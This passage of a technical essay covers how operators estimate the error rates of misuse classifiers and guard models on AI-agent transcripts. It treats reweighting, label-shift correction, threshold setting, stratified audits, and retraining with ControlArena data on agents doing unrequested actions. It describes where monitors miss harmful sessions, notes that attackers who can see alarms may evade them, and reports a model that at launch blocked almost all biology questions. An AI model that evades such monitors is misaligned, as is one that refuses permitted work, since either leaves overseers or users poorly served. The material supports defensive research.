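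Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights helped. For one type of shift, the share of prompts whose true label fell within the system's predicted set rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3, and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights for both models collapsed again. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the shift was not purely a covariate shift, since the labels changed along with the prompts, and because Llama Guard 3's effective sample size after compression was only about 20.

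The operator can detect the problem by counting how many weights are at the lower limit and by running the same procedure on two random halves of the chat data. When Leong tried the second check with the third classifier, the domain classifier reached 94% accuracy on its training data but an AUROC of only 0.53 on new data. It had memorised random differences, because the embeddings had more dimensions than there were prompts.

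Much of the separation between chat and agent transcripts would be real, and compression can hide it without making the texts comparable. A safer approach is to weight on a few features chosen in advance, such as whether an item contains commands. Tibshirani and colleagues show that this is valid if only the frequency of those features has changed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates weighted conformal prediction with two groups defined by such a feature.

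The remaining risk is that chat and agent items in the same group differ. A command in chat usually sits inside a question about how it works, while an agent's command sits in a tool call. If the FPR on agents' commands is 6% instead of 3%, the true overall rate is 4.8%, twice the estimate. The operator can check for such differences by comparing the classifier's scores on chat and agent commands with a KS test, which needs no labels. A difference in scores would show that the groups are too coarse, but the labels could still differ even if the scores were similar.

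### Clipped weights

Operators often clip large weights to stop a few items from dominating. This makes the estimate more stable but biases it towards the chat value. In the prose-and-commands example:

| Largest weight allowed | Estimated FPR | Effective sample size | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.07% | 1,664 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.55% | 784 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 2.03% | 448 | 0.80 |
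| No limit | 2.42% | 312 | 0.97 |

A limit of 20 slightly reduces the typical total error, from 0.97 to 0.89 percentage points. A limit of 5 increases it to 1.4, even though the effective sample size is more than five times as large. The bias is also dangerous for planning because it makes false alarms on agent work look rarer than they are.

Gentler alternatives have the same trade-off. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, and warns that the best choice depends on unknown features of the problem. Taking square roots here would increase the effective sample size to about 3,240 but reduce the estimate to 0.74%. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a relative ratio,

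w_α(x) = p_t(x) / [α p_t(x) + (1 − α) p_s(x)]

which can never exceed 1/α. (The paper applies it to texts and labels jointly.) With α = 0.1, the commands get a weight of 8.2 and the estimated FPR is 1.34%.

An operator can check for this bias by repeating the calculation with several limits. If the estimate keeps rising as the limit rises, as it does in the table, clipping is determining the result. Reporting how much of the total weight clipping removes also helps, and here a limit of 10 removes 60%.

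### Applications to language-model monitors

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reweighted chat data to estimate a misuse classifier's errors on agent transcripts. Leong's experiment comes closest among experiments on safety classifiers, but it used prompts, not agent transcripts.

The closest for agents is a safeguard for models that operate phones. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, trained a model to score the risk of each proposed tap or keystroke, whether the danger comes from the user, from text on the screen or from the agent's own mistake. The system carries out an action if its score is at or below a threshold τ. To adjust for changes in which apps people use, it weights each calibration step by how common its app is in deployment relative to the calibration data, and clips the result. It then chooses the largest τ that satisfies

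[Σ w_i L_i(τ) + w_max] / [Σ w_i + w_max] ≤ α

where L_i(τ) is 1 if step i is harmful and the system would carry it out, w_max is the largest weight allowed and α is the permitted rate of harmful actions.

Weighting by app avoids the problem with rich embeddings, because an operator can count apps without training a domain classifier. It assumes that steps within an app stay equally risky. It also needs plenty of data. With 1,000 calibration steps, an average weight of 1 and a maximum weight of 10, the w_max terms alone contribute 10/1,010, which uses almost all of a 1% budget before counting any harmful steps the system carries out.

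Feng and colleagues do not claim that the weighted version keeps the exact guarantee of the unweighted one, and none of their four ablation studies tests the weighting. Their weights also adjust one set of phone-agent data to match another. Chat data would be much harder to adjust this way because it contains no taps or keystrokes to reweight.

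## Label-shift correction: adjusting for a changed rate of misuse

Importance weighting corrects for a changed mix of texts, while label-shift correction adjusts for a changed rate of misuse. It assumes that harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before, and that only the share that is misuse has changed. An operator who makes this assumption needs to estimate only the new rate of misuse, and can do so from unlabelled traffic.

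### Precision at low prevalence

Label shift changes precision even though recall and the FPR stay the same. For a classifier with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1% per request, the effect is large:

| Prevalence | Alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 2.25% | 3.00% | 67% |
| 10% | 9.90% | 91% |

Low prevalence is hard to measure because a tenfold rise in misuse, from the first row to the second, increases the alarm rate by only 0.08 percentage points.

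Medical screening has the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early abnormal growths in the oesophagus, cites earlier work on how a change in prevalence mainly affects score calibration, the rule that turns scores into decisions, and performance assessment.

### From the alarm rate to the prevalence

Every alarm is either correct or false, so with π for prevalence,

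alarm rate = recall × π + FPR × (1 − π)

and therefore

π = (alarm rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

The operator measures recall and FPR on labelled chat and the alarm rate on the new traffic, then solves for π. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls this method Adjusted Classify and Count.

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) derived a version for any number of classes, which they call black box shift estimation. They later learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966. This version would suit a classifier that separates cyber misuse, biological misuse and benign requests.

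Write ŷ for the classifier's decision. The decision depends on the true label y only through the text x, so if p(x|y) stays the same, p(ŷ|y) does too. Adding up over the labels gives

p_t(ŷ) = Σ_y p_s(ŷ|y) p_t(y) = Σ_y p_s(ŷ, y) w(y), where w(y) = p_t(y)/p_s(y)

The values p_s(ŷ, y) form a table called the confusion matrix, C, which holds the share of source items with each combination of decision and true label. If μ lists the shares of target items that receive each decision, the equation becomes μ = Cw, and its solution is

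w = C⁻¹μ

Suppose that 1% of the source data was misuse and that the classifier above now flags 3% of agent requests. The first equation below counts alarms and the second counts requests without one:

0.0090 w₁ + 0.0099 w₀ = 0.03

0.0010 w₁ + 0.9801 w₀ = 0.97

The solution is w₁ = 2.25 and w₀ = 0.99. Misuse is 2.25 times as common as before, so its prevalence has risen from 1% to 2.25%. The two-class formula gives the same figure.

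The method uses only the classifier's decisions, and it works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. It requires source examples of every class that occurs in the target, and an invertible confusion matrix, which with two classes means that recall and FPR must differ. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, provided that p(x|y) is unchanged.

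### Rescaling the odds

Once the operator has a new prevalence, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that each request is misuse. The odds of misuse are the prior odds, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio p(x|y=1)/p(x|y=0). Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio alone, so

new odds = old odds × [π_t/(1 − π_t)] / [π_s/(1 − π_s)]

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves an equivalent formula for probabilities, assuming that only the base rate has changed. If the base rate rises from 1% to 2.25%, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.3, and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.69. If it falls from 1% to 0.1%, the odds fall about tenfold, and the same score becomes 0.09.

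π_s must be the prevalence for which the scores are calibrated. If a classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples and never recalibrated, π_s is 50%, regardless of the rate of misuse in chat.

The correction multiplies every request's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. Multiplying the odds by 2.3 adds 0.82 to every log-odds score, which has the same effect on alarms as lowering the threshold by 0.82. An operator who chose the threshold to meet a target FPR doesn't need the correction, because label shift doesn't change the FPR. The correction matters when the operator reads scores as probabilities, for example to flag every request with more than a 10% chance of being misuse.

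### The maximum-likelihood method

Black box shift estimation usually records only whether each score crossed the threshold. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores themselves. Their method looks for the prevalence that makes the new traffic most probable:

1. Start with the source prevalence as the first estimate.
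2. Rescale every score in the new traffic to the current estimate, using the odds formula above.
3. Average the rescaled scores. The average is the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

If the example classifier gives only two scores, one for flagged requests and one for unflagged requests, its calibrated scores are 47.6% and 0.1%, the misuse rates for those two groups in the source data. With 3% of agent requests flagged, the first average score is 0.03 × 47.6% + 0.97 × 0.1% = 1.53%. Rescaling the scores to a misuse rate of 1.53% and averaging again gives 1.90%. The next round gives 2.10%, and the estimate settles at 2.25%.

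This procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for fitting models when some data, here the labels, are missing. Saerens and colleagues warned that it might stop at a local peak of the likelihood. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the log-likelihood is concave, which rules this out.

The maximum-likelihood method averages scores as if they were probabilities, so it needs them to be calibrated. In a simplified version of an example from Garg and colleagues, a classifier is right 84% of the time on each of two equally common classes but reports 95% confidence in every decision. The first class then shrinks to 10% of the data, and the classifier assigns 0.10 × 0.84 + 0.90 × 0.16 = 22.8% of items to it. The maximum-likelihood method treats 95% as the true accuracy and estimates the class's share as (0.228 − 0.05)/(0.95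 − 0.05), or about 20%. Black box shift estimation uses the measured error rates and gets 10%. The error that overconfidence causes in the maximum-likelihood estimate is proportional to the size of the shift.

Garg and colleagues describe the two methods as versions of one procedure. Each obtains calibrated probabilities, then finds the class rates that best reproduce the new traffic. Black box shift estimation calibrates through the confusion matrix, which is reliable but coarse, since every flagged item gets the same probability. When they gave the maximum-likelihood method those coarse probabilities, it did about as well as black box shift estimation. With finely calibrated scores, its mean squared error was two to ten times lower. The advantage therefore comes from the more detailed scores, not from how the method fits them.

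The original experiments used classes much more common than misuse. Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on balanced artificial data and tested them at different class rates. When the true rate was 10%, the maximum-likelihood method estimated 14.7% on average, and the confusion-matrix method estimated 18.1%. Rescaling with either estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to over 93%, but an error of five percentage points would be fifty times a misuse rate of 0.1%.

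### False alarms mistaken for misuse

Lipton and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a pneumonia detector that normally flags about 0.1% of patients but flags 5% one January. They suggest that pneumonia has become more common. A new X-ray machine that produced slightly different images could cause the same jump, and the formula would estimate a rise in pneumonia in either case.

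The move from chat to agents is more like the new machine. In the example, chat recall was 90%, chat FPR was 1%, and the classifier flags 3% of agent requests. Suppose that only 0.1% of those requests are misuse, recall is still 90%, and the FPR has risen to 2.9%, perhaps because test names and log files trigger false alarms. The classifier would then flag 0.09% + 2.90% = 2.99% of requests, close to the observed 3%.

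| Per million agent requests | According to the formula | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 22,500 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 20,200 | 900 |
| False alarms | 9,800 | 29,000 |
| Precision | 67% | 3% |

The formula has counted about 19,000 extra false alarms as misuse. An operator who believes that two-thirds of alarms are correct might reasonably start suspending accounts, but 97% of the alarms that led to those suspensions would be false.

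The rescaled scores are also wrong. The true prevalence of misuse fell from 1% to 0.1%, so the correction should have cut its odds tenfold, but the estimate of 2.25% multiplied them by about 2.3. Even a tenfold cut would be too small for flagged requests, because an alarm is now weaker evidence. It used to be 90 times as likely for a harmful request as for a benign one, and is now only 31 times as likely. Together, these changes should cut the odds that an alarm is correct by a factor of 29. Those odds were therefore 29 times too high before the correction, and it makes them about 67 times too high.

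If the operator flags everything above a fixed probability, the correction also creates more false alarms. The number depends on how the scores are distributed. We assume that the chat scores were calibrated and that their log-odds follow normal distributions of equal width for harmful and benign requests, so a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1% imply a standard deviation of 3.6. We also assume that benign agent scores are higher than benign chat scores by a constant amount.

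| Change to the odds | False alarms per million | Misuse caught per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 900 |
| Multiplied by 2.3 | 47,700 | 934 |
| Divided by 10 | 5,600 | 739 |

The mistaken correction catches 34 more cases of misuse but raises 18,700 more false alarms. The error can also compound if the operator estimates prevalence again at the new cut-off. Using chat error rates for that cut-off gives an estimate of 3.3%, which would raise the odds further.

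Experiments with product reviews show the same kind of failure. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* trained classifiers to recognise positive reviews in one product category and applied them to another. Half of the reviews in each category were positive, so the rate had not changed. The maximum-likelihood method's estimates were still wrong by an average of 20 percentage points when applied in one direction between the categories and 11.5 in the other. Averaging the uncorrected scores gave errors of 6.5 and 5.5 points. When the category mix stayed the same, the maximum-likelihood method's error was only 1.5 points.

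Correction still helped in many of the mixed cases. When the category mix changed moderately and the share of positive reviews fell from 50% to 25%, the maximum-likelihood method was off by 2.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the average score. The 25-point change was large enough to outweigh the effect of the new texts. With misuse, the effect of new texts could outweigh the change in prevalence, because prevalence may change by a fraction of a point while the false positive rate changes by several.

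Lipton and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first things to try, even when the label-shift assumption fails. That advice may be sensible for their experiments, which used ten classes of digits or photographs, but it seems dangerous for rare misuse on a new kind of traffic. They also suggest correcting only after a two-sample test detects a shift, and Saerens and colleagues offer a likelihood-ratio test for the same purpose. Neither test would help here, because both would easily detect a jump in the alarm rate from 1.9% to 3%, and the operator would then apply the correction.

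### When label shift is a fair assumption

The label-shift assumption is most plausible when a campaign of misuse suddenly begins on a product that has not changed. Suppose a criminal forum tells its members to use a coding agent for ransomware, while the agent keeps the same tools, customers and classifier. Benign requests look as they did before, so the FPR should stay the same. If the new requests resemble earlier ransomware requests, recall should stay the same too, and the alarm rate will give a reasonable estimate of the campaign's size.

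The source data here is the agent's own earlier traffic rather than chat. A campaign built on a new jailbreak would still violate the assumption, because harmful requests would no longer resemble those in the earlier traffic. If recall fell from 90% to 45%, the formula's estimate would be about half the true misuse rate.

An operator can partly check the label-shift assumption without labelling the new traffic. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the labelled source items by the estimated w(y), then using a kernel two-sample test to compare them with the new traffic. If only the class rates have changed, the two samples should match to within sampling error. Chat and agent transcripts would fail this test because of their different formats alone.

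A simpler check is to estimate prevalence at several thresholds. Under label shift, each threshold has its own recall and FPR, but all of them should lead to the same prevalence. With the bell curves above, they disagree badly:

| Chat FPR at the threshold | Alarm rate on agent traffic | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.46% | 0.5% |

Agreement between prevalence estimates from different thresholds would be less informative than disagreement. Suppose that about 2% of benign agent requests contain security tests that score just like real attacks, and the rest score like benign chat. Every threshold would then give the same wrong estimate of about 2.2%.

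Only labeled examples can resolve that case, but a few are enough to reveal an error this large. The formula predicts that 67% of alarms are correct. If that were true, a random sample of 20 alarms would have about a two-in-a-million chance of containing three or fewer correct ones. In reality, reviewers would probably find at most one correct alarm.

The same labels give a better estimate of prevalence:

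π = alarm rate × precision / recall

If reviewers check 100 random alarms and confirm three, the estimated prevalence is 0.03 × 0.03 / 0.90 = 0.1%. The 95% interval for precision is about 0.6% to 8.5%, which gives a prevalence of roughly 0.02% to 0.28%. This range is wide, but it excludes 2.25%. The estimate no longer depends on the chat FPR, but it still relies on chat recall. Reviewing alarms can't test recall, so the operator would need seeded cases or labelled agent transcripts to check it.

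### When misuse is rarer than false alarms

Even if label shift holds exactly, the estimate is fragile when prevalence is below the FPR. The formula subtracts the false alarms from all the alarms and treats what is left as misuse. With a prevalence of 0.1% and an FPR of 1%, the alarm rate is 1.09%, of which correct alarms make up 0.09 points. A small error in the FPR can double that remainder or wipe it out:

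| FPR used in the formula | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

Measuring the FPR on 10,000 benign chat requests gives a standard error of 0.1 points, so an operator could easily get any of these results. Even with unlimited unlabelled agent traffic, the uncertainty in the chat FPR would leave the prevalence estimate with a standard error of 0.11 points, which is larger than the prevalence itself. Reducing that error to 0.02 points would take about 310,000 labelled benign chat requests.

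Negative estimates are a known defect of the method. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero before retraining a classifier, because a negative weight would reward the classifier for mistakes. Zero is no safer for odds rescaling, because it reduces every request's odds of misuse to zero and the classifier stops raising alarms. In the example with 10,000 benign requests, sampling error alone would produce an estimate of zero or below nearly one time in five.

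A stricter threshold makes the estimate more stable. With the bell curves above, a threshold with a chat FPR of 0.01% has a recall of about 46%, and the same 10,000 benign requests would give a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points. But only one of those requests would score above the threshold on average, so the operator would need a larger sample to measure the FPR reliably. Small shifts in benign scores also change the FPR by a larger factor at a strict threshold. In the table of thresholds, the FPR nearly quadrupled where the chat FPR was 0.1% and roughly doubled where it was 5%.

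### Regularised, Bayesian and online variants

Several later methods are designed to make the estimates more stable. Garg and colleagues describe a regularised form of black box shift estimation that penalises weights far from 1, so a noisy sample produces a smaller correction. In the misuse example, this would pull the estimate from 2.25% towards the source prevalence of 1%, which is still ten times too high.

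Bayesian methods report a range instead of a single number. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) sorts scores into bins, then jointly estimates how harmful and benign items are each distributed across the bins and what mix of the two best explains the new data. The interval reflects the uncertainty from both the labelled and the unlabelled samples, so an operator with few labelled examples would see a wide interval instead of a misleadingly exact 2.25%.

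The method assumes slightly less than full label shift. The texts in each class may change as long as the distribution of their scores does not. If agents' benign requests contained more code but had the same score distribution as benign chat, the estimate would remain valid. A rise in the FPR violates even this assumption, and the interval does not account for it.

Inverting the confusion matrix gives especially unreliable estimates for rare classes, so *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) adds a way for similar classes to share information. This could help a classifier with many related misuse categories, but it helps little when the only classes are misuse and benign.

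*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a method that reduces the need for calibration. The method first counts the labels of the items about which the classifier is most confident. It then works through the rest in order of confidence, rescaling each score using the class rates found so far and adding the most likely label to the count. It outperformed the maximum-likelihood method on digits and photographs. But counting only the most likely label could be a drawback when estimating misuse, because a request with a 30% chance of being harmful would count as entirely benign.

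Misuse rates can also keep changing after the first correction. Operators then have to choose how much recent traffic to use when estimating prevalence, because an hour of data gives a noisy estimate and a month of data gives an outdated one. In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) run several versions of a model that adapt at different speeds and combine them based on their estimated performance. They prove a limit on how much worse the combination can perform than the best model for each moment, and this limit grows with the total change in class rates. The procedure uses black box shift estimation to estimate class rates at every step, so a lasting rise in the FPR would bias every estimate.

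Another approach uses some labels from the new traffic. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) calibrates a classifier on plentiful source data, then uses a small labelled target sample only to adjust for the new class rates. To reach a mean squared error of ε, this method needs a number of target labels proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε^1.5 for calibrating from scratch. At ε = 0.0001, that is a hundredfold reduction, ignoring constants. The reduction depends on label shift, because the method keeps the likelihood ratios it learned from chat. If those ratios have changed, the operator has to collect more labels and recalibrate on agent data.

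## New thresholds and retraining with labelled agent transcripts

Once reviewers have labelled some agent transcripts, an operator no longer needs to assume anything about how agent work relates to chat. They can use the labels to set a new threshold for the existing classifier, which takes fairly little work, or to train a new one, which takes much more.

### Setting a threshold per session

An operator willing to disturb one harmless session in a thousand could proceed as follows:

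1. Draw a random sample of recent agent sessions that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Score each session with the complete system, including every stage of a cascade, and keep its highest score.
3. Remove the sessions that are misuse.
4. Put the threshold at the score that 0.1% of the remaining sessions exceed.
5. Run the system on known harmful sessions to see how much recall is left.

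If these session scores follow the earlier bell curve for benign agent work, with mean −4 and standard deviation 1, the old chat threshold of −1.91 flags 1.8% of them, and raising it to −0.91 brings the FPR back to 0.1%. If harmful sessions have scores centred on 0 with the same spread, the higher threshold also reduces recall from 97% to 82%. The operator has to decide whether the lower FPR is worth that loss of recall.

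Step 4 does not reliably keep the true FPR below the target. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and chose from each a threshold that at most 5% of the benign sample exceeded. Only about half of those thresholds had a true FPR below 5%, because the highest scores in a sample vary a lot by chance.

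Their remedy is to allow fewer alarms in the sample than the target suggests. Suppose the threshold is the k-th lowest of n benign scores. The chance that the true FPR exceeds the target α is then at most

v(k) = Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^{n−j}

This is the probability that n benign sessions would produce n − k or fewer alarms if the FPR were exactly α. The operator picks the smallest k for which v(k) is below a tolerance δ, such as 5%. Even the strictest choice, with no alarms in the sample, needs (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, so

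n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 0.1%, you need 2,995 benign sessions with no false alarms. For a rate of 1%, 299 sessions are enough.

A larger sample lets the operator set a less cautious threshold. With a target of 0.1% and the bell curves above, the results are:

| Benign sessions | Alarms allowed in the sample | Median true FPR | Recall at that FPR |
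|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.02% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.05% | 76% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.08% | 80% |

Reviewers don't have to read all these sessions, because only the highest benign scores affect the threshold. With 10,000 random sessions, they can read down from the highest score and stop at the fifth benign session, whose score becomes the threshold. If ten of the sessions are misuse, they read about fifteen at most. They have to read these carefully, because mistaking a harmful session for a benign one would raise the threshold.

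The calculation assumes that sessions are independent. If 3,000 sessions came from 300 customers, and each customer's sessions all scored alike, zero alarms would put the upper bound on the FPR near 1%, not 0.1%. Sampling one session per customer is therefore safer.

The bound also applies only to the kind of traffic sampled. One of the language-model classifiers that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 benign coding sessions, which puts the upper limit on its false-positive rate at 0.12% by the two-sided interval they used. The rate could still be much higher for customers who do incident response.

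### Recall needs harmful sessions

The same 3,000 sessions give only a very imprecise estimate of recall. If 0.1% of traffic is misuse, a random sample of 3,000 contains about three harmful sessions. Even if a classifier caught all three, the 95% lower confidence bound on its recall would be only 37%.

Showing that a classifier's recall is above 90% takes at least 29 harmful sessions, even if it catches all of them. A random sample would need about 29,000 sessions to contain that many if misuse occurs in 1 in 1,000 sessions, or 290,000 if it occurs in 1 in 10,000. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overreach for testing auto mode, which is why the confidence interval around its miss rate was wide.

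Operators usually fill the gap with attacks by red teams, who are paid to misuse the system. The result then depends on whether they count all attempts or only the successful ones. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks by an automated red-teaming agent to check whether their probe, at the 5% setting, would have flagged them. It would have flagged about 93% of them, reducing the share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%.

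The probe looks worse when results are counted by type of harmful behaviour. The red-teaming agent had succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 behaviours, and the probe missed at least one success on 16 of those 77. This count is probably closer to the real risk, because a determined attacker can keep trying. The attacks were also recorded before the probe existed, and an attacker who could see its alarms might do better.

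### Auditing traffic that raised no alarm

Many teams review only flagged sessions, because most of the misuse they can find is there. This lets them measure precision but not recall. If reviewers confirm misuse in 600 of 1,600 flagged sessions, precision is 37.5% whether the classifier missed 400 cases or 40,000.

A stratified audit divides all traffic into groups by score and reviews a random sample from each. The operator then scales each result up to the size of its group:

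estimated misuse = Σ_h N_h · (m_h / n_h)

where N_h is the number of sessions in group h, n_h the number reviewed and m_h the number found to be misuse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator to audit language-model outputs. The scores only define the groups, so they don't have to be accurate for the estimate to be valid. Random sampling within each group is what matters.

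Suppose that a million sessions include 1,000 cases of misuse and the classifier catches 600.

| Group | Sessions | Actual misuse | Reviewed | Misuse found | Estimated misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 600 | 200 | 75 | 600 |
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 30 | 300 |
| Everything else | 988,400 | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The audit finds most of the misses with modest effort, but it estimates recall at 600/900, or 67%, when the true figure is 60%. Zero cases in a sample of 2,000 is also compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, which would mean almost 1,500 further misses and a recall of only 25%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the largest group, where reviewers are least likely to find anything. Splitting that group with a different kind of classifier would help, because different kinds of classifier are less likely to miss the same cases.

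Reviewers in this example confirmed 105 cases in 3,200 sessions, and an operator who forgot the weights would wrongly conclude that 3.3% of traffic was misuse. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the general point about evaluation that an audit of difficult cases can reveal failures but can't estimate precision on real traffic without a justified sampling model and weights.

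In practice, measuring recall also takes more labels than measuring precision. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a classifier that sorts reports of incidents involving language models. Its precision check used 323 labels, while its recall check used 1,200 incidents from every tier of the data. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which concerns money laundering, avoids the problem by keeping every illicit transaction and sampling only the legitimate ones. That works when the illicit cases are already known, but the difficulty with misuse is finding the cases.

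### The cost of labels

Reading a full agent transcript might take an hour at the median length in Alfano and colleagues' data, about 19,000 tokens. At that rate, one person would need about a year and a half to complete the 3,200 reviews in the audit above.

Even short transcripts take a lot of expert time to label, as the test set for *AgentDoG* shows. Four language models labelled 500 synthetic runs, which averaged nine turns. The models agreed on 273, and people spot-checked a fifth of those. Two experts from a pool of ten independently reviewed each of the other 227, and a third settled any disagreement.

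Language models can do more of the labelling. Alfano and colleagues used one to answer a branching series of policy questions about each chunk of a transcript. They labelled a chunk only if every plausible path through the questions led to the same answer. This produced over a million training labels. They excluded chunks without a clear answer from testing as well as training, so the published error rates are probably lower than they would be on all traffic.

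Privacy also limits the supply of transcripts, which can contain a customer's source code, access keys and personal records. The customer may not have agreed to let anyone read them. Developers can use their own employees' sessions, logs from volunteers or synthetic transcripts, but all of these differ from ordinary traffic. Alfano and colleagues found that data from deployment was harder to classify than their synthetic transcripts at the same thresholds. A developer who measured errors only on the synthetic data would therefore have underestimated them in deployment.

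### When a new threshold is not enough

Moving a threshold trades false alarms against misses but leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Suppose the scores of harmful agent sessions centre on −2 instead of 0, much closer to the benign mean of −4. Recall at an FPR of 0.1% is then only 14%. To catch 80% of harmful sessions, the operator would have to flag 12% of benign ones. No threshold gives an acceptable result, so the classifier needs retraining or better input.

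Published results often don't show whether a classifier needs a new threshold or retraining. *AgentDoG2* (2026) tested guard models on long agent runs that averaged 49 tool calls and 57,500 tokens. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both had an F1 of 0.0. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is 0 when a classifier catches nothing. The models may have failed to score unsafe runs above safe ones, or they may have ranked the runs well but given them all scores below the threshold. An operator should plot recall against the false positive rate on labelled transcripts before retraining.

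In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested whether three guard models scored unsafe agent runs higher than safe ones. The two runs in each pair had identical messages and the same final tool call. They differed only in the tool's description, which in the unsafe run lacked information that the call depended on. The guards scored the unsafe run higher no more often than chance, so no threshold could have separated the safe runs from the unsafe ones. On pairs that differed in openly harmful content, the same guards ranked over 70% correctly.

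The guards' activations still contained the information needed to rank the tool pairs, and a simple linear readout of them ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the readout's accuracy fell to near chance, as it should. A missing detail in a tool's description is very different from misuse by a user, but the result suggests that a developer may be able to fix a poor ranking by training a small probe on labelled transcripts, without retraining the whole guard.

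### Martin and Roger's transfer experiments

Martin and Roger provide the most direct evidence on how far training on chats can help a developer who has many labelled chats but few labelled agent transcripts. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer classification questions with a single token, 1 or 0. Their cyber dataset had about 50,000 synthetic two-turn conversations, labelled by whether the user was seeking help with cyber harm.

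The target data came from ControlArena, a set of environments where an AI agent either completes a coding task faithfully or also does something that nobody requested. The researchers had about 4,000 transcripts from four environments. They used two environments for training and kept the other two for testing. The measure of transfer was

share recovered = (A_chat − A_none) / (A_agent − A_none)

where A is the AUROC on the test environments after training on chats, on agent transcripts or on nothing. Training on the cyber chats gave the 75% mentioned earlier. For example, if the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.80 and training on transcripts raised it to 0.96, the chats alone would have raised it to 0.92.

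Training on chats also helped when the developer had some labelled transcripts. The researchers added increasing numbers of cyber chats to the ControlArena training set, and performance was still improving at 14 chats per transcript, even though one might expect that ratio to produce little more than a cyber-harm classifier.

Both the format and the question changed between training and testing, because the target task was to detect unrequested agent actions rather than misuse by the user. Transfer might be easier when the question stays the same, as it would for a misuse classifier moving from chat to agents, but the study didn't test this. It also excluded one set of transcripts for being too long, and it generated the chats with prompts that specified only clear-cut cases. AUROC is also a poor guide to how many cases a classifier misses at a low false positive rate.

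Martin and Roger used the learning rate that gave the best test-set results when training on agent transcripts. This probably lowered the transfer result, and a rate tuned for the chats might have recovered more than 75%.

They also found two ways this training goes wrong. In the first, which they call overflowing, the model learns a broader rule than the prompt states. After training on cyber harm, it also flagged chemical harm and misinformation when the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. In an agent product, this would cause false alarms on subjects the classifier was not meant to cover.

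In the other failure, which they call sticking, the model ignores a new prompt when the data resembles its training data, as with the question about French users in the first section. Sticking could be a serious problem under concept shift. Suppose a developer rewrites the policy so that a port scan counts as misuse when an agent runs it without permission. A classifier that learned the old rule from similar requests might keep applying it despite the new prompt.

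Further training on general instruction-following largely fixed both problems but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. Finishing the classification training before starting the instruction training kept the benefit of the classification training, whereas shuffling the two together overwhelmed it. A classification example contributes one token to the training loss, while an instruction example contributed about 4,000 on average, so the main comparison had 3,000 classification tokens and 800 million instruction tokens. Giving classification examples 125 times their usual weight in the loss also helped.

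Training Qwen3-8B to classify cyber chats with a single token also improved its classification when it reasoned before answering, raising its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94. This suggests a way to train with fewer labels. Martin and Roger had the model label data by reasoning, trained it on those labels to answer with one token, and repeated the cycle five times. The final model performed nearly as well as one trained on true labels. Most of these experiments used a single family of models, so the gains may differ in size for others.

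### Anthropic's biology update

The best-documented retraining of a deployed misuse classifier concerns biology. At launch, Claude Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions so that Anthropic could release the model while it worked on a more precise classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that, in its own tests, an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

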